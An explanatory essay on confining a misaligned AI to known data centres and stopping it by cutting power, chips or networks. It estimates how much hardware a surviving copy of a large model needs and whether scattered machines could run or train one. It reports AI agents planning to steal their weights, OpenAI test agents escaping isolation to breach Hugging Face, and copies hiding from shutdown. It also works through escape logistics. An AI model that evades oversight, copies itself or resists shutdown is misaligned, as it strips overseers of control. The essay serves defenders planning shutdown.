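# Confining a misaligned AI to known data centres and stopping it through its compute

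## What it means for an AI system to be in one place

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude is software that runs on physical machines. The largest systems run mostly in data centres, which are industrial buildings full of computers. A system is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. One blunt way to stop such a system is to find its machines and switch them off, disconnect them or, at the extreme, destroy them. "Compute" means computing power, and "compute targeting" means stopping an AI system by denying it chips, power or network connections, lawfully or by force.

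Most people come to the subject by asking whether we can just unplug the AI. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a meeting with British Foreign Office staff who wanted to know this. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, says in Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that we can, at least locally, and that a cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them". Scribner disagrees, arguing that strong systems run across many computers and have no single plug.

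Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also answer no in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies find it hard to turn off a source of revenue. They say that when AIs planned to steal their own weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model), the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as a contrived test or a model too incompetent to succeed. They also argue that a system smarter than people would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, a refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or smaller copies on stolen computers.

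A recent case counts partly against the argument about the companies' reluctance. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt technology already in operation, Perez (2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A developer can evidently take a flagship product offline when a government insists. But Anthropic contested the order and had restored access by 1 July, and the models did nothing to obstruct the withdrawal. The argument about timing is harder to test because it is a prediction about systems more capable than today's. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind such predictions need further defence before they can support fears of human extinction.

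Vermeer's full answer is less reassuring than the line about the cable. He calls a worldwide cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do", and he expects the local tools to work only while defenders know where the system is running. Much of the disagreement over unplugging an AI system is about whether defenders can locate it.

### Chips, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplications that can run at the same time. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). A server usually holds several accelerators. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, with its power supply, cooling and outside connections.

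Developers use this equipment for training and inference. Training produces the model. The cluster processes enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly measuring how far the model's output is from the desired output and making small corrections to a very long list of numbers called the weights. At the end of training, the weights are a file. During inference, servers load the weights into their accelerators' memory, take in a request and compute a response piece by piece. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. An instance may serve many tasks in parallel, and the operator of a popular model runs a great many instances at once.

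Anyone with a model's weights and suitable chips can run it. A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and running it doesn't require the equipment that trained it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on electricity shutdowns, points out that running a model takes far less compute than training it. The sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. A government with a complete list of the world's large training clusters would still not know all the places where a copy could run. The number of those places depends on how much hardware a copy needs.

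### Four things that can be in different places

Asking where an AI system "is" can produce four different answers.

The weights may be stored on disks in the developer's data centre, in a backup, with a cloud partner or with a customer who has licensed them. They do nothing while stored, because the running instances do the computing. Those instances need accelerators and power continuously, so a power cut stops them.

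The agent software is an ordinary program that passes the model's output to tools and websites and sends the results back. It can run on a laptop in a different country from the model. An investigator who traces a suspicious action to a machine may have found only this program. Cutting the link to the model leaves the program idle, though someone could connect it to another instance of the model or to a different model.

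Finally, there are the effects the AI system has already set in motion, such as stolen passwords, payments, altered files, conventional malicious software, and people who have acted on a message. These can continue with no model running anywhere.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario that shows how far apart the four can be. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner lets space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and creates more credentials for itself. The instances are in one building, but the developer still has the base model, the firm has the adapted one, and the effects are in hundreds of other organisations' networks. Cutting the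 building's power would halt the agent, but those credentials would remain valid until each organisation found and cancelled them.

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Of these, 700 compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, the company's defenders detected the break-in and ended it within their own systems before they knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days later.

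*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a general objection to the off switch: stopping a component is different from stopping the process it takes part in. The paper accepts that operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, and that this is a practical safeguard in many settings. But a process may involve several AI systems, cross organisational boundaries, or consist partly of outputs that people and other software have already acted on. Switching off one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too.

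The distinction is sound, but how much it matters depends on the process. Self-spreading malicious code needs nothing more from the model that wrote it. An agent that has to answer its opponents' moves needs fresh inference at every step, so it can neither plan nor adapt without running instances. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that isolation boundaries, monitoring and coordinated shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene in a distributed system, provided that someone has assessed these safeguards against the whole process. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often a process outlives its model.

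### One facility, several facilities, unknown hardware

Three situations call for quite different responses.

1. The system is in one known facility. Every running instance and every usable copy of the weights is in a single identified building. A model still in internal testing, under tight security, might come close to this.
2. The system is in several known facilities. This is the normal condition of a commercial model whose weights have not leaked.
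3. The system is on unknown hardware. At least one instance or usable copy is on machines that nobody has identified, whatever else is running in known places.

A system is localised if all its running instances and usable weights are in identifiable facilities, whether one or several. It is no longer localised if even one copy is unaccounted for.

It can also be hard to identify all of the "several known facilities" where an AI runs. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog post from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, describes what switching off that model would have involved. OpenAI offered it through ChatGPT and several programming interfaces, from data centres around the world, which might have meant dozens of separate systems. Microsoft ran its own service with the same model, and both companies probably had further instances in internal experiments, perhaps without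 a full list of them. Somebody knew about each building, but there may have been no one who knew about them all. An overseer who missed one would have been dealing with unknown hardware without realising it.

Writers often assume different situations. Colgan and colleagues consider only agents that run on identifiable hardware and could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes a system that is, or soon will be, globally distributed, and deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres. Its finding that the global tools are unlikely to be reliable is therefore not evidence against local shutdown.

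### When a system counts as out of control

Location also bears on the meaning of "loss of control", which has no single accepted definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines it more broadly, as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Vermeer, also at RAND, defines it as systems operating outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended, and calls such a system a rogue AI.

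The two definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be hard to reverse. Suppose a misaligned system is doing serious damage from one known building, and the building's operator is willing and able to cut the power. Under RAND's definition, control has already failed, and cutting the power restores it. Under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, there was no loss of control, because regaining it was easy. Their narrower definition is more useful for judging compute targeting because it considers how easily a system can be stopped. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion was alarming but probably not a loss of control.

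Bengio and colleagues report wide disagreement about how likely such scenarios are. Some experts consider them implausible because they think either that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

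### What has to be true for compute targeting to work

Sienicki and Sienicki find three assumptions in the claim that people can just switch an AI off: that people identify the dangerous activity in time, that the activity is confined to components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. These assumptions expand into five conditions when people try to stop a system through its compute.

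1. Someone has identified the hardware. That takes two discoveries, that something is wrong and where the instances are running. A system on unknown hardware fails here by definition.

2. The people who want to stop the system can reach that hardware, physically and legally. Colgan and colleagues, who place cutting off the electricity grid last on a six-step ladder of responses, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it swiftly within the law. Perez's study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that such gaps in authority are common. In 632 of them a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional. Among autonomous systems the pattern reversed, with a technical gap in 30 cases out of 35, but 23 of the 30 were vehicles and robots, so the figure has little bearing on data centres.

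3. Action comes before copying. Colgan and colleagues treat this as a race. If an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. Defenders can shorten their side by deciding in advance. According to Scribner, OpenAI's procedure since the Hugging Face incident is that responders to an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

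4. No usable copy survives. Winning the race is not enough here, because a copy may be an old backup, a customer's licensed version or a thief's. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accordingly separates containment, which arrests the incident, from neutralisation, which has to follow before anyone lifts the emergency measures. A contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to restart. A participant in a scenario exercise in Washington describes that kind of defeat in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The players shut the AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but they needed a few months to do it, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers. As evidence this is thin. It was a game, and the result depended on the premise that a very capable system can run on so little hardware. A copy without enough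 suitable chips is not a usable one.

5. The cost is bearable. Data centres do other people's work as well, and a widely used model may itself have become part of how hospitals, banks or utilities operate. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access and still find itself unable to intervene, because it has no workable alternative to the system it wants to stop. Independent fallback systems and staff who can still do the job by hand bring that cost down. Vermeer told Hall that even where a switch is trivial to build, the incentives are against using it, given what a shutdown costs a company in operations and against its competitors. What counts as bearable also rises with the danger: for the worst incidents Gruetzemacher contemplates closing down power infrastructure and accepting catastrophic collateral damage, if the alternative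 is the end of humanity.

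## How much hardware a running model needs

Whether a leftover copy of a large model's weights is usable depends mainly on memory. An accelerator chip works on numbers held in its own fast memory. The weights of a leading model are far too big for any one chip, so operators spread them over as many chips as their size requires. Those chips can't be too far apart, because they have to exchange intermediate results for every token, the fragment of text (usually a short word or part of one) that a model produces at each step.

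### The memory for one copy

A running copy needs this much memory:

*parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × working memory per conversation*

The parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit precision. The working memory, called the KV cache, stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them before each new token. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer.

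The makers of the strongest closed models do not publish parameter counts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes them for its Kimi models, and anyone can download the weights. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI says that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, is the same size, according to 问舟's article on a Chinese technology news site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). The best closed models may be bigger, so figures for Kimi could understate the hardware they need.

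At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1,400 gigabytes, but the actual files total 1,561 gigabytes. According to the deployment guide from Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, the files are larger because Moonshot stores only the model's "experts" at four bits and keeps most of the rest at sixteen. Experts are parallel blocks inside a layer. K3 has 896 per layer and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. This design saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may use any of the other experts.

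AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators. Whether K3 fits on one such server depends on the type of accelerator. The memory figures below come from Runpod, and the server counts come from *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for SGLang, a free program that runs models.

| Nvidia chip | Memory of eight chips | Eight-chip servers for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1 |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 2 |
| H100 | 640 GB | 4 |

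Eight B200s have 25 gigabytes too little memory to hold Kimi K3. Eight B300s have more than enough, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the team behind another such program, describes the model as barely fitting. Older chips also work if there are enough of them. Hyperstack, another GPU rental company, ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers at $64 an hour, though the official guidance does not list that chip.

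The B300 server has about 743 gigabytes left for working memory. K3 needs unusually little of it because about three-quarters of its layers compress the whole conversation into a record of fixed size, and only the others store something for every token, according to SemiAnalysis' technical article *Kimi K3* (2026). The dimensions on SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reference page imply a fixed part of about 0.43 gigabytes per conversation and a growing part of about 28 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would then take 4 gigabytes. In practice the total is about 29 gigabytes, because when eight chips share the work inside each layer, each normally keeps its own copy of the growing part. Sixteen such conversations need about 460 gigabytes, which is consistent with Runpod's advice that sixteen fit comfortably.

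A copy of a near-frontier model can run on one machine that fills part of a rack. A company serving the public would use more hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, and Runpod describes its single server as a platform for evaluation and light internal use. But anyone searching for a surviving copy would have to look for hardware as small as that single machine.

### Two ways to split a model

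If nobody will provide a suitable server, the copy has to run on scattered machines. A model is a stack of layers, 93 of them in K3, and the computation for each token passes through them in order. There are two ways to divide the stack among the machines.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layer, giving each machine a run of consecutive layers. The first machine runs its layers and passes the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the next. The last machine produces the token and sends it back to the first, which needs it to begin the next token.

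Splitting within layers, or tensor parallelism, gives every machine a slice of every layer. Each machine computes part of a result, and all of them must exchange and combine their parts before any can continue. In the plain version that the vLLM team describes, they do this twice per layer. Each exchange takes very little time inside one rack. The team measured 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight accelerators, or 9 milliseconds per token. With 93 layers and two exchanges in each, one exchange can take no more than about 0.05 milliseconds.

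A message between distant cities takes far longer. *DeServe* (2025), a paper on running models over scattered GPUs, gives around 60 milliseconds between the east and west coasts of the United States. Taking a round 50 milliseconds, and ignoring the time for computing and for sending the data itself, the minimum delay per token is:

- by layer: number of machines × 0.05 seconds
- within layers: number of layers × 2 × 0.05 seconds

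Ten machines in a chain therefore need at least half a second per token, because the data crosses nine links forward and one back. A 60-layer model split within its layers needs 6 seconds per token, however few machines share the work, and the 93-layer K3 would need 9.3. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly splits models by layer between sites and splits within layers only across GPUs in the same machine.

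Ten machines is also a low estimate for K3 on home equipment. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 gigabytes of memory. An average layer of K3 takes about 17 gigabytes, so each card can hold only one. With one card per household, the chain would be 93 households long.

K3 reasons at length before it answers, so a useful example is how the delays affect 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Arrangement | Time per token | Time for 20,000 tokens |
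|---|---|---|
| K3 on eight accelerators in one rack (measured) | 0.009 s | 3 minutes |
| Chain of 10 machines, 50 ms apart | at least 0.5 s | 2.8 hours |
| Chain of 93 home computers, one K3 layer each | at least 4.65 s | 26 hours |
| 60-layer model split within layers, 50 ms apart | at least 6 s | 33 hours |

Speculative decoding reduces the delay by having a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. In vLLM's tests, each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens on coding and 2.6 on creative writing, and the speed for a single user roughly tripled. If each pass yielded as many tokens on the ten-machine chain, the chain would produce 5 to 9 tokens a second instead of 2. That would be fast enough for some purposes, but still more than ten times slower than the rack without speculative decoding.

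Reading is limited more by bandwidth than by delay, because a model can process many tokens of a document in one pass. For each token, K3 passes a list of 7,168 numbers between machines, which is 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A 100,000-token document therefore requires sending 1.4 gigabytes over every link, which takes nearly ten minutes at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. K3 would probably have to send more than this. SemiAnalysis points out that its later layers draw directly on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, and a chain of machines has to pass those along too.

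### Batching restores the total but not the speed

When a single token is moving down a chain of ten machines, at least nine of them are idle. Operators therefore group conversations into batches and keep several batches moving through the chain at once, so that each machine has something to compute while other results are in transit.

Suppose the ten machines handle ten batches of 32 conversations at once, or 320 in total. Each conversation still gets at most two tokens a second, because each token still has to go round all ten machines, but together the conversations get up to 640 tokens a second. With lists of K3's length, each link would carry about 73 megabits per second. A good home connection can download at that rate, but many cannot upload at it. Each machine also needs working memory for all 320 conversations.

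Data centres depend on the same effect. One user on eight accelerators gets 111 tokens a second, or 14 per accelerator. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator in its high-throughput settings, with many users at once. A data centre's advantage over scattered hardware is therefore much larger for one urgent train of thought than for bulk work. Sorting through a million stolen documents divides into independent pieces, so a slow chain with enough conversations in progress could do it. When responding to a defender who is changing passwords in real time, each step depends on the result of the last, so the work can't be split up in this way.

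### Measured results over the internet

Petals, a system from 2022, showed that volunteers' machines could run a large language model together over the internet, with each machine holding some of the model's layers. Later projects treat it as the baseline to beat. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on Petals, repeats its finding that even an ordinary gaming card can compute a full step of a 176-billion-parameter model within a second, so raw computing speed is not the main obstacle on such hardware.

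Chen and colleagues measured how much of a model's running time is spent moving data between machines. They split LLaMA-30B, a model with roughly 30 billion parameters, across three gaming GPUs and gave it 32 conversations at once. With the GPUs in one data centre, moving data took 10 milliseconds per step, about 18% of the total time. With the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it took 58 milliseconds per step, or 57% of the total time.

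Their own system, BloomBee, tries to hide or shrink that traffic. It compresses the data without loss, sends it in small batches while the GPUs carry on computing, and chooses how many layers each machine holds. In a test that limited the links to 20 megabits per second, it produced 67 tokens a second, 1.76 times as many as Petals. Across real sites in California, New Jersey and Canada, it produced 108 tokens a second, compared with 89 for Petals.

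Those totals cover 32 conversations, so each one got between 2 and 3.4 tokens a second. The internet is only partly responsible for these low speeds, because the same software, without its optimisations, produced only 104 tokens a second when the machines were in one data centre, or about 3 per conversation. On this evidence, a well-designed system loses perhaps a third of its total output on poor home connections and little or nothing on good ones.

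This result for scattered hardware is better than the arithmetic might suggest, but it comes from short chains and a small model. K3 has more than ninety times as many parameters as LLaMA-30B, and a chain of gaming cards long enough to hold it would add a delay at every link. The 20-megabit test limited the bandwidth between machines that were side by side, so it did not include the delay that distance adds. Chen and colleagues intend their system for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large sets of documents overnight.

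Speculative decoding greatly helps K3 in a rack but helped less here. It raised output by 12.5% in the data centre and by 1% at 500 megabits per second, and it lowered output at 250. The guessed tokens also have to cross every link, and a batch of 32 conversations produces many of them. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the bandwidth needed to break even rises in proportion to the batch size, so a single conversation should benefit more than these tests show.

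*Parallax* (2025) addresses a different problem. Volunteers' machines vary and their connections change from minute to minute, so the system chooses a chain of GPUs for each request using current measurements of delay. The reported gains in speed and reliability are over other decentralised systems, so they do not show that such a network can match a data centre.

BloomBee's planning software also tends to concentrate the work on fewer machines. It leaves out those with slow connections. In one test it moved the conversations' working memory from the GPUs to the computers' ordinary memory, which let two GPUs do the work of three. On the 20-megabit links, total output rose by more than a fifth because the data had fewer links to cross. Anyone running a model on scattered machines has the same reason to use a few good ones close together, which are easier for a defender to find than a thousand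 weaker machines.

### One copy and a workforce of copies

An AI system that controlled every instance of a popular model would have something like a workforce. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the largest operating site, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling. Nvidia rates its DGX B200, a server with eight accelerators, at a maximum of 14.3 kilowatts, so 946 megawatts would power about 66,000 of these servers.

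A B200 server is just too small to hold K3, so each copy needs two, and 66,000 servers would hold 33,000 copies. B300 servers draw roughly the same power and hold a whole copy each, so a site using them could hold about 66,000 copies. At sixteen long conversations per server, it could run a little over a million conversations at once. These figures are upper limits, because networking and storage equipment take some of the power and operators use much of their capacity for training and other models. They still give the right order of magnitude for what a system might lose if its operators cut it off from a site of this size.

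If the AI kept ten B300 servers somewhere else, it could hold 160 long conversations at once instead of a million. OpenAI's July test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in involved about 1,200 agents. Running that many K3 agents, each with a long conversation in memory, would take 75 servers. The AI would also get less from each chip, since serving is more efficient at large scale, and losing any one of the ten servers would remove a tenth of its capacity. It could not do research that needs thousands of parallel experiments, or train a successor of the same size by ordinary methods.

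Renting one B300 server at Runpod's price of $71.92 an hour costs about $630,000 a year, which a successful criminal operation could afford. Renting 66,000 of them at that price would cost more than $4.7 million an hour, and that many may not be available to rent.

A system running on a single server could still do harm. One K3 conversation at 111 tokens a second produces 9.6 million tokens a day, so a copy could plan, write code and correspond with people around the clock. A copy with one server is as capable on any single problem as a copy with a thousand, except where the problem rewards many attempts in parallel. Cutting a system down from a large site to a few servers removes whatever abilities depend on scale, but each remaining copy is as skilled as before. How much this reduces the danger depends on whether the danger came from the system's scale or from the skills of each copy.

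### Smaller and cheaper models

The hardware needed for a given level of ability falls over time, partly because of compression. At 16 bits per parameter, K3 would take 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot reduced this to about 1.6 terabytes by training the model to work at four bits, so the four-bit version is the original and there is no better version to compare it with. Others have compressed it further. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a volunteer's version that uses two and a half bits for most of the compressed layers, and Runpod mentions a "1-bit" version of 594 gigabytes, which averages 1.7 bits per parameter. In principle, the "1-bit" version would load onto one server of eight H100s instead of four such servers, with very little memory left for conversations. Compression this severe usually damages a model, so the version that fits on one server is likely to be weaker.

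Distillation goes further by training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can run on much less hardware, sometimes a laptop, but it has its own weights, is usually less able than the original, and takes compute to train. A misaligned model that used distillation to survive on poor hardware would leave a successor that might not share all of its aims.

Prices reflect the combined effect of better models, chips and software. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent within 18 months. If the whole fall came from needing fewer servers, work that fills 66,000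 of them today would fit on about 5,000 after a year and 400 after two. The number of servers needed is probably falling more slowly, because prices also depend on competition and the cost of chips and electricity.

For someone with only a few machines, the price of a token is a poor guide to how much hardware a model needs. Tokens are often cheap because the model, like K3, computes with a small fraction of its parameters, but it still has to keep all of them in memory. They may also be cheap because requests are batched across dozens of accelerators, which a single server cannot do. The minimum number of machines depends on the memory needed for one copy of the model, and it falls only when models of the same ability get smaller or chips get more memory, both of which do happen. A server with eight B300s has 3.6 times the memory of one with eight H100s, so K3 needs one of the newer servers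 or four of the older ones.

At the frontier, developers have used much of the extra room to build larger models. vLLM's guide *Kimi K2.6* lists a requirement of about 640 gigabytes, or four B300s, for an earlier model in K3's family. K3 needs about two and a half times that for its weights alone. A model that leaks today will therefore run on more of the world's machines over time, while the strongest model at any given time may still need at least a full server of the newest chips.

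## Whether training can be spread over many sites

A misaligned model that had escaped to a few servers could keep working there, but it would need more training to improve its weights or produce a successor. If that training requires a large data centre, defenders who control the large data centres can prevent it without finding the escaped copy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper on AI governance, describes centralised training as an attractive lever for governments because big clusters are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. This lever could become less effective if cloud companies spread a single training run over several distant clusters, or if volunteers trained a model together over the internet.

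### Synchronising at every step

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and a single training step goes as follows:

1. Each site takes a different share of the current batch of text.
2. It runs that share through its copy and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight, showing which way and how strongly to adjust each weight to reduce the error.
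3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

No machine can start the next training step until the exchange is complete. This works inside a data centre. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second and separate servers exchange tens. Home connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange at 60 megabits per second would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

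If every machine must wait for the others, one failure can also interrupt the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours.

### Training alone for H steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that sites should synchronise far less often. DiLoCo is short for "distributed low-communication". Each site starts a round with the same weights, trains alone on its own data for H steps, and only then tells the others how its weights have changed. If θ is the shared set of weights at the start of the round, θᵢ is what site i has after H steps, and there are k sites, the update is:

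- average change: Δ = (1/k) × the sum over all sites of (θ − θᵢ)
- new shared weights: θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish with 0.90 and 0.94. The weight fell by 0.10 at one site and 0.06 at the other, an average of 0.08. The simplest choice of OuterOpt subtracts this average from the old value to give 0.92, the mean of the two sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got poor results from simple averaging and better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds.

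The saving in bandwidth is easy to work out. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has an update of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If a step takes 10 seconds:

- exchanging at every step: 16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second
- exchanging every 500 steps: 16 terabits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 3.2 gigabits per second

Data centres can get 3.2 gigabits per second from existing connections. A household connection of 60 megabits per second would take three days to send one update, but a training round lasts only 83 minutes.

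The second figure also assumes that a site can spread the transfer over the whole round. In the original method, the sites stopped training while they exchanged everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removed most of that wait by synchronising one part of the model at a time while training continued. It also cut each exchanged number to four bits. In the example, this would lower the rate to 0.8 gigabits per second.

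In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed updates much more heavily. Each site sent only the largest changes, one in 64, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This takes about 0.22 bits per parameter, including the bits that record which weights changed, so the 2-terabyte update would shrink to 27 gigabytes. The sites synchronised every 30 steps, which would need about 0.7 gigabits per second in the example. Combining this compression with a 500-step interval would in theory reduce that to 44 megabits per second, but the experiment does not show that a model would still learn well.

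### The cost in quality

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo mainly on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight sites that synchronised every 500 steps (H = 500). They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, and ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and compute scored 15.30. Ordinary training scored 14.72 when it used the same data in eight times as many smaller steps, but that took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%.

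Adding sites helped less and less. Going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI, drawing on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that using eight sites instead of one reduces model quality as much as cutting compute by a third. If the trend held, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. That is a long way to extrapolate, but it suggests that a few well-equipped sites are much better than many small ones.

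The method seems to work at least as well on larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports matching ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters divided among eight groups of chips. Nobody has published a comparison at the size of a frontier model.

### The memory each site needs

DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites but not the memory each site needs, because every site still holds the whole model. Training takes much more memory than inference because the site also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages for every parameter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a site with 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory training a model of 91 billion parameters, and one with 2,304 gigabytes training a model of 160 billion, which is about 14 bytes per parameter in both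 cases.

At that rate, training Kimi K3 would take 39 terabytes of memory at every site. That would require 17 eight-chip B300 servers per site, while one such server is enough to run the model.

Splitting the model by layer avoids this limit, as it does for inference, but in training the intermediate results must travel in both directions. Avraham and colleagues of the company Pluralis Research compress those results about a hundredfold so that home internet connections can carry them. In their system, each machine holds one of the model's seven stages, and several machines hold copies of the same stage in case some drop out.

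### The largest runs so far

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 82% of time spent computing |
| Nvidia test | 2025 | 340 billion | 2 data centres | not given |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 at once | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Google test | April 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
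| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over 40 days | 63% of the output per unit of compute of an H100 cluster |

The efficiency figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. A site can spend 94.5% of its time computing even though each computation improves the model less than it would in a single cluster.

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the training runs over the public internet. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and the work of 17 on average counted towards each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising. The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so the size of a distributed model is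 a poor guide to how well it performs.

Each participant in Covenant's training over the internet needed at least eight B200 chips, a full data-centre server. Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Their compression figures imply that one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second, so the real connections were probably faster.

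Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular idea of volunteer training, since most of its machines were consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, and training continued. The trade-off was a small model. The network was also partly centralised, since one program admitted new machines and Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. Covenant's participants relied on a commercial storage provider to exchange updates. A defender who couldn't find the machines might still find these services.

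### Frontier developers' own sites

The companies with the most compute have less need for any of this, because they can lay their own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia linked two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart in a test of training a 340-billion-parameter model. Microsoft has described a wide-area network that would let distant sites train a model together.

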